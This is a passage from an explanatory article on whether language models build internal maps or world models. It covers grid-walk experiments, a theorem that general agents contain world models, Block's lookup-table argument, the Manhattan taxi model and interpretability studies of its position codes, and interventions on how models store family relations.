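Written reasoning should remove that obstacle because a model can list the links from the walk, draw the grid and count two places down. Lepori and colleagues gave the task to four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The walks were 1,500 tokens long. The Gemini models could use up to 5,000 reasoning tokens, and the GPT models set their own limits.

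Some models did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models had near-perfect scores when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they could work out the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognised that it was a grid of the right size, although this didn't require them to put any word in the right place. All four models scored better when told the size of the grid and that the examples linked positions on it, but this did not solve the problem.

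The researchers also turned off Flash's reasoning and cut Pro's to its minimum of 128 tokens. Pro generally did worse with less reasoning, on both the rule task and next-word prediction. Flash's results were mixed, and it sometimes did much better without reasoning, especially when predicting the next word on a line.

Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written reasoning, Flash had to rely on what it had learned from the walk during its forward passes, and that this was sometimes more reliable than a faulty chain of thought. Copying could also explain the improvement on lines, since Flash needs only one link from the walk to produce the next word. In either case, more reasoning does not always help a model use what it has read.

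### Practice on other grids

Later research shows that models can learn to do the task from worked examples. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put up to 32 solved problems before the question. Each had its own walk, example pairs and answer, and placed the words differently, so the model could learn only how to do the task, not where any word was in the new problem. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested, and the solved problems helped even when their grids had a different shape.

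Matsutani and colleagues tested whether three Qwen3 models used the grid more when the prompt contained solved problems. They could decode the grid from the models' vectors equally well with or without solved problems. They then removed the part of the vectors that carried the grid and compared the damage with that from removing an unrelated part of the same size. They tested each model on five kinds of grid. In all 15 cases, removing the grid did more harm, relative to removing the unrelated part, when the prompt contained 16 solved problems than when it had none. The difference was statistically significant in 12 cases. With solved problems, the models were at least partly using a representation that they had largely left unused without them.

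Much of the improvement came from the models more often choosing, as they saw more solved problems, one of the three words that the example pairs had left over. When the researchers shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroyed the information about links, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. Shuffling made a much bigger difference to three stronger models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80 percent with 32 solved problems, even with its reasoning effort set to "none" and its replies limited to 16 tokens.

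GPT-6.1-Terra was therefore using the links in the walk to answer a new kind of question, without writing out a search. But it may not have needed a map of the grid. On the 4 by 4 grid, a model could rule out the 13 words already used, then search the walk for a remaining word exactly two links from the one in the question. There are 56 ways to choose the question and the other pair missing from the examples, and in 36 of them the correct word is the only remaining word two links away. If the model guessed at random in the other 20, this method would be right about 80 percent of the time, as long as the walk included all the links. Ruling out this method would require example pairs that leave several words two links away, so that the model could find the right one only by knowing its direction.

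## What success on every possible destination would prove

If a model gives the right number of steps for all 28 pairs of places in the eight-place town, an examiner who has never seen the town can use the answers to map its streets. A street directly joins each of the nine pairs for which the answer is "one", and none directly joins the other 19.

The examiner can't safely skip a question. If the town also had a street from A to G, only the distance between A and G would change, from two steps to one. Without asking for that distance, the examiner could not tell the two towns apart.

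Questions about a single destination reveal less. If the model names the best next place on the way to E from each of the other seven places, its answers identify seven of the streets. They don't identify B-C or H-A, because no shortest route to E uses either.

Correct answers for every pair therefore contain the whole street plan, but the examiner put the plan together. A model that searched the text separately for each question would give the same 28 answers. A table of 28 stored numbers would too, and the examiner would draw the same town from it.

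### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this argument in *General agents contain world models*, which also covers actions with uncertain results. They show that any agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of its environment to another.

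The environment is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability P that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. The agent can get from any state to any other, and always knows which state it is in. In a town, the states are places and the actions are moves. If a given move from a given place always leads to the same next place, every P is 0 or 1. But suppose the street B-F has a drawbridge, and a walker who tries to cross from B reaches F with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays at B.

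The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that determines the next action from the goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching E, then D, then A. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. This condition is called a regret bound, and δ is the maximum failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time.

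For any n greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If δ is 0.1, the error for the drawbridge is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. The error is zero when P is 0 or 1, so an examiner could recover the street plan exactly if there were no drawbridge.

The result doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If such an agent is at B and wants to be at F next, it has to know that crossing the bridge gives it the best chance, but not whether that chance is 90 percent or 10 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limits on any of the probabilities, because any choice would be optimal if every action had the same chance of success.

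### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. To measure the drawbridge, an examiner could offer two options:

- make a particular first move, then try to cross from B ten times and reach F at most k times;
- make a different first move, then try to cross from B ten times and reach F more than k times.

The first move shows which option the agent has chosen. After that, the agent has no control over the bridge, so its chance of success depends only on k and the bridge's probability.

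| k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k crossings | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

As the examiner raises k, a perfect agent switches options at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts give a more precise estimate but require deeper goals, and ten attempts require a depth of 21.

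The examiner then does the same for every combination of place, move and result. If the examiner knows that streets always lead to the same place, one attempt for each combination is enough to find out, for example, whether a certain move from B leads to F. The nine answers of "one" gave the same information about the eight-place town.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. But for the most-trained agents, the average error still fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. These agents planned using an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but it does not show what the procedure would recover from an agent built without one.

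### Random choices and hidden places

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for failure rates below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two options by coin toss every time and still meet the regret bound, so we could learn nothing from its choices.

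Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in. The result holds even if all the places look the same and the agent can never tell where it is, because the goals have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and will eventually have tried the bridge ten times, so it needs to know only which option is more likely to succeed.

The goals also refer to the real places, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent sees, because an agent in a town where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the streets. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove a related result for environments that reset from time to time. Their procedure recovers a model of what the agent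 will observe.

Another of Cifuentes's results, for agents that don't choose at random, requires success only on simpler goals. In the original proof, "at most six crossings" covers 848 different orders of success and failure. Cifuentes needs only goals with two sequences, such as crossing or failing several times in a row. With the drawbridge at 0.7, a perfect agent prefers three crossings in a row (a chance of 0.343) to one failure (0.3), but prefers one failure to four crossings in a row (0.240). Those two choices alone show that the bridge's probability is between 0.682 and 0.725.

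### How much success the theorem requires

With three possible moves at each of the eight places, there are still more than 10^43 two-sequence goals of depth three, but the proofs use only a small fraction of the goals they allow. The town has 192 combinations of place, move and result, so Richens and colleagues' procedure would take 1,920 questions with ten attempts at each.

Tests of language models usually include far fewer questions about any one place. Li and Zhu's maze experiment required only one route per maze, so even a perfect score would have left the passages away from that route largely untested.

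Success at one goal does give some information about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward and chooses its action from the current state alone. They prove that, to someone who starts with no knowledge of the environment, the agent's policy gives exactly s log m bits of information, where s is the number of states and m the number of actions. For eight places and three moves, that is about 12.7 bits, just enough to record one of three moves for each place.

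Uniform success may also be unrealistic to expect. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that considers only its current state and goal will exceed any fixed regret bound once the goals are deep enough. They therefore test one transition at a time and certify those where the agent does well. In one comparison at depth 100, their error bound was 0.67 percent, compared with 5.31 percent for the original theorem. However, deciding which transitions to certify requires a separate estimate of the true probabilities.

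Researchers tested this in a maze of 625 squares. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently collected the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. A language model's knowledge of a town could be just as uneven, so correct routes are good evidence only about the streets they depend on.

### Where the recovered map comes from

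Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model, for example to plan. The theorem also does not show where in the system the world model is. If a language model has the street list in its prompt and searches it well enough for every goal, it meets the regret bound, and an examiner can recover a map of the town from its choices, but that map may only be a copy of the list in the prompt.

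Even when the prompt contains no description, the theorem does not support the idea of an internal layout, because the model it recovers contains only the chances of getting from one state to another, not positions or straight-line distances.

### Tables of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every possible conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. After each remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how a system produces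 it.

The table of 28 distances is a small example of such a machine. It gives the correct distance for every pair, and an examiner can recover every street from it, but looking up a distance doesn't involve tracing a route.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that a table might not be as trivial as it looks. A programmer could automatically convert a program that models a mind into an enormous table, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. Similarly, a program could build the distance table by searching the street list once for each pair, saving the 28 results and deleting the list. The answers would still come from a search, but one that finished before anyone asked a question.

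A more common reply to Block is that the table would be too large to exist. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is about what intelligence means, and adds that anyone who excludes the table because of its size has already accepted that internal processing matters. But size is a fair objection when the question is how real language models find routes.

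The objection that a table of every answer would be too large to memorize is weak if the questions are only about distances. A city with 1,000 places has 499,500 pairs, so a table with one byte per pair would take up about half a megabyte. A model with billions of parameters could have room for that.

The table grows much faster if the questions also include street closures. In a city with 1,500 streets, it needs about 280 trillion answers if three streets are closed in each question, and more than 10^450 if any number can be closed. Varying the closures is therefore a better way to rule out stored answers than asking about more pairs.

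Describing a new town in each prompt has the same effect as randomly numbering the star graphs. Eight labelled places allow about 268 million different street plans, and 20 places allow more than 10^57, far too many for a model to have stored all the answers in advance. But a search over the text needs only the street list and a method, so the number of possible towns doesn't rule it out.

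## Wrong routes from a model that holds an accurate map

Neither correct routes nor wrong ones prove whether a system has a map. For example, a visitor with an accurate street map will still take wrong turns if they are mistaken about which corner they are on. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a language model that fails a task must lack the ability the task is meant to measure.

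Researchers have examined this assumption in a model that learned to give taxi directions in Manhattan. In 2024, one team concluded from the model's mistakes that it had no coherent map of the city. In September 2026, another team looked inside the same model and found an accurate map.

### Learning Manhattan from taxi rides

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street is a one-way link with one of eight compass directions as its label. The researchers made three sets of training routes:

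- The shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides (2.9 million routes).
- "Noisy" shortest paths between the same points, after lengthening the streets at random to imitate traffic (31 million).
- Random walks through the streets (91 million).

They trained a separate transformer from scratch on each set. Each training example contained the origin, the destination, a series of directions such as "N NW NE" and an end marker. It did not name the intersections along the way, so a model had to track the taxi's position itself. The prompt contained no description of the streets, and the models wrote no reasoning, so any information they had about Manhattan had to be in their weights.

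On new pairs of origin and destination, between 96 and 99 percent of the models' rides were valid. Each model assigned its highest probability to a legal turn almost every time.

### The compression and distinction tests

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a map. Suppose the places in the eight-place town are in order around the circle, and the possible moves are "clockwise", "anticlockwise" and "across", which is legal only on the street B-F. A system that always answers "clockwise" never makes an illegal move and eventually passes through every place, without any information about the town.

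Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. They defined a state, q, as the current place together with the destination. Let W(q) be the set of continuations legal from q, and M(s) the set the model accepts after a route s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above a threshold, 1 percent in the main tests.

The compression test uses two routes of equal length, s1 and s2, that end in the same state. In the town, a taxi can reach B by going clockwise from A or anticlockwise from C. If the destination is E in both cases, the model should accept "across, anticlockwise" after either route, because it leads from B to F to E. The pair passes if the model accepts after s2 every continuation it accepts after s1, and the score is the average share of pairs that pass. The researchers checked this by sampling 30 continuations after s1 and testing them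 after s2.

The distinction test uses two different states, q1 and q2. Suppose one taxi is at A and another at H, both heading for D. Either can go clockwise or anticlockwise, so their next moves do not tell them apart. But "clockwise, across" is legal from A and illegal from H. Let B be the set of continuations like this one, which are legal from q1 but not from q2 and differ in legality only at the last move. Let B′ be the corresponding set for the model, which it accepts after s1 but not after s2. Then

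recall = |B ∩ (M(s1) − M(s2))| / |B|

precision = |B′ ∩ (W(q1) − W(q2))| / |B′|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of differences in the model that are real. If the model also accepted "across" from A but not from H, its precision in this example would be one half, because that move is illegal from both. A model that accepted the same moves everywhere would score 1 on compression but 0 on recall, so neither test is enough alone.

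The researchers also introduced detours by replacing some of a model's moves with other legal ones. The last two columns of the table give the share of valid rides when they replaced 1 percent or 75 percent of moves at random.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
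| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The random-walk model distinguished states almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. In a harder version of the detour test, the researchers replaced the model's moves with the legal move it ranked lowest. When they replaced 75 percent of moves this way, only 51 percent of its rides were valid.

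Press coverage made the detour results sound worse than they were for the random-walk model. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1 percent of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. That figure fits the shortest-path model, but the random-walk model still got 99 percent right. The experiment also replaced 1 percent of the moves rather than closing streets.

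### The impossible map

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's rides. They sampled 6,400 pairs of intersections and had the model produce a ride for each. A program traced the rides on the real map. When it reached an illegal move, it added the false street that let the ride continue for the most steps. The finished map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have had to pass over other streets.

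To test whether a model with the right map could have produced this picture by making occasional slips, the researchers took correct rides and changed directions at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Vafa says in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that the model "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

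One of their measurements didn't fit this conclusion easily. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the random-walk model's vectors, and it identified the taxi's current intersection 99 percent of the time. But this didn't show that the model used that information, because a model may not use everything a probe can decode.

### Looking inside the same model

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the random-walk model that Vafa and colleagues released. For each intersection, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections to get a code for that intersection. To decode the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was nearest to the model's current vector. Using vectors from layer 18 of 48, on rides not used to compute the averages, this method was right at least 90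 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections.

To test whether the model used these codes, the researchers made what they call a teleportation edit. Suppose intersections X and T are each one move from the goal, but X is south of it and T is west. With the taxi at X, the researchers subtracted X's code from the model's vector and added T's. If the model uses the code to choose its next move, it should now go east instead of north. In a sample of 200 such cases, it chose the correct move from T 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the researchers used codes for random intersections and never without an edit. In the full test, the edit succeeded in more than half of cases for 94 percent of the intersections they could test.

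A map must also include the streets between intersections. The code for an intersection almost always showed exactly which moves were legal there, and the researchers ran two further tests to examine where those moves led. In the first, they inserted an intersection's code, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's code grew most at the next step. The correct intersection's code grew most for 76.6 percent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 percent. In the second, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict the next intersection from the model's current vector. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections left out of their training.

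Beckmann and colleagues consider the second test more reliable, partly because scores on the first fell late in the training of a smaller model that was otherwise improving. But the second result is harder to interpret because the codes also contain latitude and longitude. A probe might learn that "north" usually moves the taxi by about a block, then pick the nearest intersection. In the first test, the model itself has to work out where the move leads. The score on that test is lower but still far above chance, since there were 4,516 intersections to choose from.

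### Finding the way to the goal

The model has a separate signal for the compass direction from the taxi to its goal, which the researchers decoded with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they changed the signal, the taxi followed the new direction. When they removed it, at least 99.5 percent of the taxi's moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent.

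So the model appears to combine a record of the streets with information about direction. It favours legal moves, especially those that lead towards the goal. This resembles the combination of an internal layout and a list of streets in the eight-place town, and the model can do it without tracing the whole route in advance.

The model's routes are also very long, because the random walks it learned from wander. On journeys between places 10 to 25 moves apart, its successful routes averaged 3.72 times the length of the shortest path. The researchers cut this to 1.26 times by subtracting a single vector during each ride, while the share of rides that ended at the goal fell only from 95 to 89 percent. The model had enough information to give much shorter routes than it normally did, so route length was a poor guide to the quality of its map.

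### How an accurate map produces illegal turns

The model has to fit more than 4,500 intersection codes into vectors of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions. The codes therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. The angle between an intersection's code and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, whereas codes that did not overlap would be 90 degrees apart.

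Because of the overlap, a signal for one intersection partly activates the codes for others. If the true position has strength s, and c is the cosine of the angle between its code and a wrong one, the wrong code starts with strength c × s. It becomes stronger than the true code if random variation favours it by more than

(1 − c) × s.

At 48 degrees, c is about 0.67. If s is 500, the variation has to favour the wrong code by about 165, but if s falls to 250, about 83 is enough. When the variation is that large, the model chooses a move that would be legal at the wrong intersection but may be illegal at the real one.

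Many of these mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes. In the eight-place town, B and F are the only places where a taxi can go across. If their codes were close together, a model that mistook F for B could still choose a legal move. A model that mistook A for B might choose to go across where there is no street. The model also uses its record of recent positions to correct its location, and it recovered from about two thirds of such mistakes within five moves.

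The model made illegal moves mainly on long rides. In the rides used to draw the map, the typical goal was 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The signal for the taxi's position became much weaker when the model had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 5.4 percent of positions met both conditions, but they accounted for 57.4 percent of illegal moves. Overall, 8.5 percent of rides contained an illegal move.

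At that rate, the drawing program would have 544 chances to add a false street across 6,400 rides. The model losing its position could also explain why random errors produced a cleaner map. When Vafa and colleagues changed one direction in a correct ride, the rest of the ride still continued from the right intersection. A model that has lost its position may write the following moves as if it were somewhere else, and the program then has to add a street to fit them. Beckmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

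### Detours and failed pairs

Under the harder detours, 25.6 percent of rides contained an illegal move. A single forced move did not noticeably weaken the position signal. But the model's lowest-ranked move usually led away from the goal, so repeated detours kept the taxi far from its destination late in the ride.

The compression results are the most direct challenge to the claim that the model had no coherent map. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, they could decode the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, so the model still represented its position correctly when the test began, and the failures arose later, in the continuations.

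They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was up to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. Even at the longer distance, the model still had the correct position at the start of almost every continuation.

The test is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 moves, and the model has to accept every one of them after the second route. If disagreements were random, a rate of one in about 3,500 moves would fail half the pairs. With the threshold at 1 percent, a move can count as a disagreement if its probability is 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other. With the threshold at 0.01 percent, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. Lowering it to 0.0001 percent raised compression to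 0.99 but reduced recall to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues judged the model incoherent at every threshold, which is hard to accept given its scores at 0.01 percent.

### Repairing the position signal

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about mental states in language models, argues that we can still credit a model with an ability after it fails a task if something other than a lack of that ability better explains the failure. Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by clearing the interference from the position signal. At the points where the model went wrong on the long rides, this reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of failure.

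They also reinforced the correct position after every move of a ride, without changing the model's weights.

| Test | Normal model | Correct position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the goal despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This is good evidence that the map was usable and that the model had trouble locating its position on it. But the edit prevented only about a quarter of the failures under detours and a third of those in the compression test. Either reinforcement at one layer was too weak to repair the signal fully, or the model also had other problems.

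### What remains of each result

Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a map by the routes a model accepts, and by that definition the random-walk model did not recover the map of Manhattan. Their tests also correctly predicted that the model would be unreliable after many detours, which would matter to a passenger. But they were wrong to treat inconsistent output as proof that the model had no consistent map inside.

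The same inference was much closer to the truth for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues' decoding method worked at least 90 percent of the time for only 12.7 percent of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1 percent in the noisy one. Both models still had a usable signal for the goal's direction. A trained probe could also read the shortest-path model's position fairly well, but using the probe's directions to change that position worked less often than using the averaged codes. So bad routes are some evidence of a bad map, especially when a model fails as soon as a ride departs from its usual pattern.

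The type of route used in training had a similar effect in the small grid models that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. One model, trained on random walks, used internal coordinates and could complete loops without the earlier directions from layer 8 of 12 onward. The others were trained on shortest paths and kept relying on those directions.

A model can also become more reliable without much change to its map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the same Manhattan random walks, but for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75 percent random detours, 85 percent of the ordinarily trained model's rides were valid, compared with 95 percent for a model that also learned to predict its own next internal state. Teoh and colleagues took the second model's cleaner reconstructed map as a sign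 that its internal map was also better.

Beckmann and colleagues could decode 99.7 and 99.9 percent of intersections in these two models by their usual standard, hardly more than the 99.6 percent in the original model. But the smaller models lost track of their position far less often, on 0.56 and 0.24 percent of moves, compared with 1.52 percent. The internal tests measured what the models' maps contained, while the behavioural tests measured how reliably the models used them. The second smaller model also had a somewhat better record of the streets, so its cleaner drawing may reflect both a better map and more reliable use of it.

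The taxi case is only partly relevant to language models that read about a new town in a prompt. The taxi model learned one city from millions of rides and had to keep thousands of intersections apart. A model that reads about eight places has far fewer codes to confuse, and if it writes its route as A-B-F, the last letter gives its current location. With written reasoning, it can also check each move against the street list. A model with an accurate map could still give wrong routes in this setting, but probably for other reasons. Lepori and colleagues' models, for example, largely failed to use a grid that could be decoded from their vectors, whereas the taxi model used its map to choose legal turns throughout most rides.

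## What measurements inside language models show

Researchers found the taxi model's map by reading its internal states and then changing them. The same two methods can help show whether a language model given a description of a new place builds an internal graph or layout, or goes back to the words for each question.

### Reading a state and changing it

To read information out of a model, researchers usually train a probe to predict some fact from the model's vectors. When the fact is a number, such as a coordinate, they often report how well the probe did as

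R² = 1 − Σ(true value − predicted value)² / Σ(true value − average value)².

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

A high score shows that a probe can decode the information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also supply some of the information itself. Suppose a model's vector for each place in the eight-place town records only that place's neighbours. A probe trained on many questions about that town could learn that the place next to both A and G is H, and give H's position on the circle, even though the model has no layout.

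Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing its vectors and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. They can set vectors to zero (ablation), copy them from another run of the model (patching), or add a chosen vector (steering). Because the model itself produces the answer, any predictable change must come from information the model can use.

Interventions can mislead too. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers added a vector for a direction, such as "right", just before the model output an object's position. The model often output the new direction, but the vector might only have made the word "right" more likely, without moving the object on any internal map. An intervention gives better evidence of a map when it leads to an answer that the inserted material does not contain.

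### Three names and two relations

Qin and colleagues ran such interventions in October 2026. They tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The models ranged from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters.

Each prompt stated two relations among three names, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", then asked a question such as whether Alice was Carol's grandmother. The 14 settings included family trees, ages, places north or south of each other, and genes that activate or repress each other. The models had to answer directly in one word, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's thinking mode. Models with more than about ten billion parameters were reliable in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

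The researchers recorded a model's vectors for the two statements at every layer, replaced some with vectors from another prompt, and asked a question while keeping the altered set fixed. Because the statements came before the question, the model had to use the same vectors for every question.

In one experiment, researchers gave models the prompt "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol" and replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from another prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". If the vectors held only the names, the prompt would in effect become "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't say who Eve's daughter is. The models answered that Eve's daughter was Carol and her mother was Alice, so the vectors for "Eve" must have included her role as the middle person in the family as well as her name.

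The researchers also swapped the vectors for the first "Alice" and the first "Beth". If the model worked out the relation from word order when it reached the question, it should then have treated Beth as the mother. Its answers hardly changed after this swap, or after the researchers swapped any codes the model might have computed for each word's position in the prompt.

Searching the text and using an internal graph are the two methods hardest to tell apart from answers alone, and these experiments distinguish them. For descriptions this short, the models had already recorded who was related to whom before the question appeared.

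The vector for a name turned out to be roughly a sum:

vector(name, role) ≈ vector(name) + vector(role).

Subtracting a name's vector in one role from its vector in another cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. The researchers calculated this difference using other families, then added it to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's. In most settings, the models answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged roles. The difference vector contained neither name, so it could not have supplied the answer directly. The method sometimes failed in the ordering tasks, possibly because later words also carried copies of the roles.

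### Links or positions

An internal record of a family could consist of separate links, which the model combines when a question comes. Or the model could work out each person's position in the family as it reads, so that the relation between any two people is available at once. To find out which, Qin and colleagues spliced together the internal states from two prompts:

1. The model read "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's granddaughter.
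2. It separately read "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister.
3. The researchers took the vectors for the last words, "has daughter Carol", from the second prompt and put them in place of the same words in the first.
4. They asked the model how Alice and Carol were related.

The spliced words are identical in both prompts, so their vectors can differ only because of what the model read earlier.

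If the model stores links, the spliced vectors record only that Carol is Beth's daughter. The link from Alice to Beth still comes from the first prompt, so the model should answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter.

If the model computes positions in advance, the spliced vectors should encode Carol's position relative to everyone mentioned before her. In the first prompt, Beth is one generation below Alice and Carol is two below. In the second, Beth is one generation above Alice, and Carol is level with Alice. The vectors spliced in from the second prompt should keep Carol level with Alice, and the model should answer that she is Alice's sister.

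The answers generally matched the first prediction across models and settings. The models had mostly stored pairwise links and combined them when asked, so their internal record was more a graph than a layout. This was true even of north-south and east-west relations, which positions along a line would have represented well.

Family trees produced exceptions. When the researchers reversed the splice, putting the end of the "daughter" prompt into the "mother" prompt, Gemma-3-27B's answers to some questions matched the prompt that supplied the spliced words. With the same vectors, its answer to another question still followed the links. It also had trouble with whether Beth was Carol's mother, although this was true in both prompts.

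Positions explain that last difficulty more easily than stored links do. After the reversed splice, Beth would be one generation above Alice and Carol two below Alice, so a mother and her daughter would be three generations apart. Gemma may therefore have had information about both links and positions, and used them for different questions. Qin and colleagues do not know what determined which it used. Llama-3.1-70B also did not follow the links in one case, with the splice in its original direction.

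The experiment is better evidence of how models store links than of how they find routes. Following two links in a row involves no choice of direction, whereas a model tracing a route through the eight-place town has to choose between B and H at the first step. The star-graph results suggest that even when a model has every link, a route can be too long for it to trace in a direct answer.

### A planted false memory

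Qin and colleagues also changed what the models retrieved from the record. Attention retrieves information through pairs of vectors called keys and values. The key helps determine whether a later token retrieves the pair, and the value is what that token receives. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model has to go from the name Beth to her role, follow the link to the mother's role, and find the name that belongs to that role.

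The researchers replaced more and more keys and values with averages over many prompts, which removed their information about names. In Gemma-3-27B, performance did not fall much until only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 percent of the total, still contained this information. The researchers then replaced the remaining values that supplied the name Alice with values for Daisy.

The model still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but now said that Beth's mother was Daisy. No single family tree fits both answers. The first question starts from Alice's name, so the model finds her role using the keys, which the researchers had not changed. The second question asks for the mother's name, which the model gets from the altered values.

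This is a problem for tests that check whether all of a model's answers fit one map, because the answers here conflicted even though the links between roles were intact. The conflict arose because one name was wrong in one direction only. In some other settings, mostly ordering tasks, the edits did not have the predicted effect. The researchers suspect that unedited keys and values contained other copies of the names.

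### Opening and closing streets

Two years earlier, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with mazes. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, they trained small transformers on mazes that had no loops and fitted within a 7 by 7 grid. The prompt listed the pairs of connected cells in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, and the model had to write the route. The two models they studied had about 19 million parameters each and solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of mazes.

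In the first layer, some attention heads copied both ends of each connection into the vector for the semicolon that followed it. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector into a few features from a large set. With it, they found features for individual connections, much like the links in an internal graph.

When Spies and colleagues switched a connection's feature on or off, the model could produce a route for a maze with that connection added or removed, although the prompt had not changed. Switching connections on worked better than switching them off. This is strong evidence that the models used their internal record of the maze to choose routes, because editing one connection in that record could change the route.

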